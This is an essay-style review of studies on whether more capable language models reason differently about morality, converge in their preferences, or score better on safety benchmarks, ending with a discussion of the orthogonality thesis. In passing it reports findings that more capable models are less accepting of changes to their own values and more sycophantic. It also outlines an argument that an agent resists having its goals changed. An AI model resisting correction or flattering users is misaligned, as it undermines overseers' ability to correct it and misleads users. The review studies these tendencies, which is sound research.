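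A larger study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. A model judge sorted the models' reasons into those about outcomes (consequentialist) and those about duties, rights or fairness (deontological). A model's MMLU score had no significant correlation with its balance of reasons (*r* = −0.23, *p* = 0.22). That *p*-value implies about 30 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.14 for the correlation. A strong trend towards consequentialist reasons as MMLU scores rise is therefore unlikely, but a moderate trend towards deontological reasons is possible.

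The overall figure hides two opposite trends. As models scored higher, they gave more outcome-based reasons when the groups differed in size and more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal. This fits the explanation that ability helps a model apply a value, in this case by distinguishing when numbers matter from when they can't settle the question.

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. On a scale from −1 (all duties) to 1 (all outcomes), the reasoning model scored closer to outcomes in five of the six pairs, and the average shift across all six was 0.16 in that direction. Two of the pairs were each a single Qwen model with reasoning on and off, and their shifts were 0.17 and 0.22. Different weights cannot explain those two results, so they are the best evidence here for a utilitarian shift.

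But ordinary models asked to reason before deciding saved the larger group more often, and gave fewer outcome-based reasons, than when they decided first and explained afterwards. Saving more people is also a poor sign of utilitarianism in these dilemmas. The car has to hit someone, so a person who thinks every life has equal worth could choose to save the larger group without believing that only outcomes matter.

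Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched reasoning on and off in five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no common shift. The verdict changed in only 1% to 9% of 100 scenarios, depending on the model. The ethical theory that the model gave as its basis changed more often, in 9% to 19%. DeepSeek's answers moved slightly towards utilitarianism, while three other models stayed about the same. But Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, so its stability is weak evidence of how longer reflection would affect its answers.

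On 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when the models reasoned. This could be a small sign that reasoning brings models together, though some of the increase was likely due to chance because Madur chose these scenarios for the models' earlier disagreement. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so the models must have agreed slightly less on the others.

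More discussion can also change a model's moral judgments without making it a better utilitarian. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by having two or three copies of each discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, groups of all six models came to find the harm more acceptable than a single copy did. Human groups shift the same way because they pay more attention to consequences. The models instead became less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and friends, depending on the model.

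If ability mainly helps a model apply a value, stronger models should also be better at applying values they don't use by default. A study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim offers some support for this. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers even when instructed to decide on deontological grounds, largely without following the instruction, while o3-mini followed it. A model that can argue from either theory when instructed is more capable than one that can only use its default, but a test that counts utilitarian answers would not measure this difference.

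*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) favours shared training as an explanation for how models justify their answers. On Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, the average response ranged only from 5.28 on a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem. People usually vary more between dilemmas. The paper concludes that the models have learned a fixed style and aren't reasoning about the problem, but this conclusion is too strong, because someone with firm principles might also apply them to every dilemma. A better test would be to change a morally important fact and see whether the verdict changes.

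Together, these studies suggest that reasoning makes some models more decisive and more willing to count lives, especially when the prompt describes a dilemma in full, but they do not show that reasoning makes models utilitarian in general.

### Preferences that become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values across a much wider range of subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to prefer it:

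probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If *x* is 1 unit better than *y* and both have a *σ* of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

Models with higher MMLU scores fitted this formula better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time.

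The models' utilities also became more similar to one another as MMLU scores rose. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect it comes from overlapping training data. This is plausible, but much of the same pattern could arise if higher-scoring models answer less randomly, because random error makes correlations between models look smaller.

Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.8. By the usual formula for measurement error, two weak models whose utilities have a reliability of 0.3 would show a correlation of 0.24, and two strong models with a reliability of 0.9 would show 0.72. The strong models would look far more alike even though their values are no closer than those of the weak models. Researchers could measure each model's reliability by fitting its utilities twice, from separate sets of choices, and then correct the correlations for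 it.

The mistakes that models share give some support to Mazeika and colleagues' explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Shared training might explain why two models choose the same wrong answer, whereas good reasoning doesn't. Models may also share mistakes because some wrong answers are tempting to any good but imperfect reasoner.

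Critics have mostly attacked the forced choices. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a rating scale. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when one was included.

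This is a serious problem for any claim that GPT-4o openly values some nationalities more than others. It doesn't fully answer Mazeika and colleagues, who had already said the model might deny such a preference if asked outright. A small preference could still matter when a model has to choose, such as when it ranks applications for emergency aid, but neither experiment tested this.

Coherence may also be weaker than it first seemed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed if, against a given statement, its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. A model that would rather cure a mild illness than build a stadium, for example, should also prefer curing a severe one. On average, the models passed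 59.5% of the time.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model passed 25% of comparisons, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning turned on, the figures rose to 58%, 74% and 59%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale.

However, a model also passes their measure if it always rejects the outcome, no matter how good the outcome becomes, because its chance of choosing that outcome never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80%) but responded reliably to improvements in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure of all. Reasoning also made all three GPT-5.4 models respond less reliably to improvements. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be rigidity, which would fit Himmelreich's finding that reasoning models give more decisive answers.

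A model's consistent preferences may not influence what it does in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent preferences in seven models and then offered outcomes the models ranked highly as rewards. For example, a prompt might say that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's essay won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), about what chance would give. Telling the models how important it was to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so they could have done better work.

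Some values did affect how well the models wrote. The models did worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt named no cause, and judges preferred the essay written for the harmful cause only 40.5% of the time. Post-training had probably taught the models to avoid such causes. That aversion is strong enough to affect their essays, but their preferences among countries or policies may be too weak to have a similar effect.

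### Safety benchmarks that track ability

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found that the direction of the correlation depends on the kind of test. It combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the weighted average that best separated the models. It then correlated this score with safety benchmarks across a few dozen chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

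| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with ability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. We would expect the first result if ability helps a model recognise what people consider wrong, but a model with this knowledge won't necessarily act on it.

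The paper describes the correlations for the two tests of behaviour as low because its question is whether capability raises safety scores. For a reader interested in values, −0.67 is a strong negative correlation, meaning that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The correlation was almost the same (−0.66) for models without chat training, so chat training alone can't explain it. A stronger model may be better at working out what the user believes.

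Results from newer tests are still mixed. MoReBench scores correlate only weakly with those on other benchmarks, which suggests that its rubrics measure something besides general ability. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU scores were less favourable to outcomes that gave AI coercive power, but also less accepting of changes to their own values. A developer might welcome the first tendency and worry about the second, so it makes little sense to ask whether capable models have better values overall.

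### What the correlations say about orthogonality

None of these correlations can refute the orthogonality thesis, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Even if all 23 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested shared every value, someone might still be able to build an equally capable model with very different ones. A lack of correlation wouldn't prove the thesis either, because it covers far more goals and levels of intelligence than anyone has tested.

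Experiments that deliberately change a model's values are more informative than a correlation. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the weights in a reward, the resulting models covered a wide range of political positions. If such models scored equally well on proofs and programs, that would be direct evidence that models at current levels of ability can state different values, though much more capable systems could behave differently.

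The correlations are more useful for predicting the next model. A developer who reuses the same data and methods has some reason to expect similar values, even if the thesis is true. The prediction is much less reliable when the training changes, particularly if shared training produced the correlation.

### The argument that good reasoners converge

Some people expect intelligence itself to lead to good values, but one simple argument for this is weak. In this argument, more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, and cooperation helps with almost any goal, so smarter AI systems will be more moral. Ren and colleagues list it among the intuitive arguments they distrust. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit can stop when cooperation no longer benefits it. The correlation among people may also depend on things that AI systems lack, such as a human upbringing.

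A stronger version is the moral realist's objection to the orthogonality thesis. It holds that there are moral truths, that a good enough reasoner can discover them, and that a fully rational agent who discovers them will act on them. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays shows why this view is attractive. His preference depends on a seemingly arbitrary distinction, and he might give it up if he thought about it honestly. Many people's moral views make similar exceptions for outsiders. If reasoning tends to remove arbitrary distinctions, reasoners who start with different moral views could move closer to agreement, as mathematicians do when they check one another's proofs.

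The third claim is the hardest to defend, as Bostrom's reply suggests. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a response to the philosopher Totschnig, explains why a highly intelligent agent might never change its goal. An agent that only wants to maximise a fixed measure, such as the number of paper clips, will judge any plan by that measure. It will reject a plan that it foresees would make it care about something else, because it would expect fewer paper clips as a result.

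A defender of convergence can answer that this describes a particular design, since people revise their goals by reflecting on them and a language model has no explicit measure that it must maximise. That is fair, but it shows only that some reasoners could converge. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that reasoners that don't converge are possible.

It is easier to test whether the models people actually build converge. Researchers could train several copies of one model towards different values while keeping their scores on checkable tasks equal, then give each copy more time to reason about contested questions, without new data or rewards. If better reasoning leads to a particular value, the copies should move towards it from every starting point, including those on opposite sides of it. The result should also hold when the questions are reworded, and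 the models' conduct should change along with their answers.

The shared conclusion should also differ from what the training text would predict, or the models may just be repeating the most common opinion in it. One test would be to train a model only on text from before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether more reasoning led it to condemn slavery. Madur's slight increase in agreement and utility convergence both fall well short of this evidence. Moral philosophers have reasoned carefully for centuries without settling questions such as whether to push the man off the footbridge, so any convergence on them may require far more ability than people have.

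Even if the result is positive, the models might have converged because they learned from text that reflects the same human concerns. Text from before 1700 still comes from people who feared pain, loved their children and depended on their neighbours. An agent without those concerns could reason just as well and reach different values.
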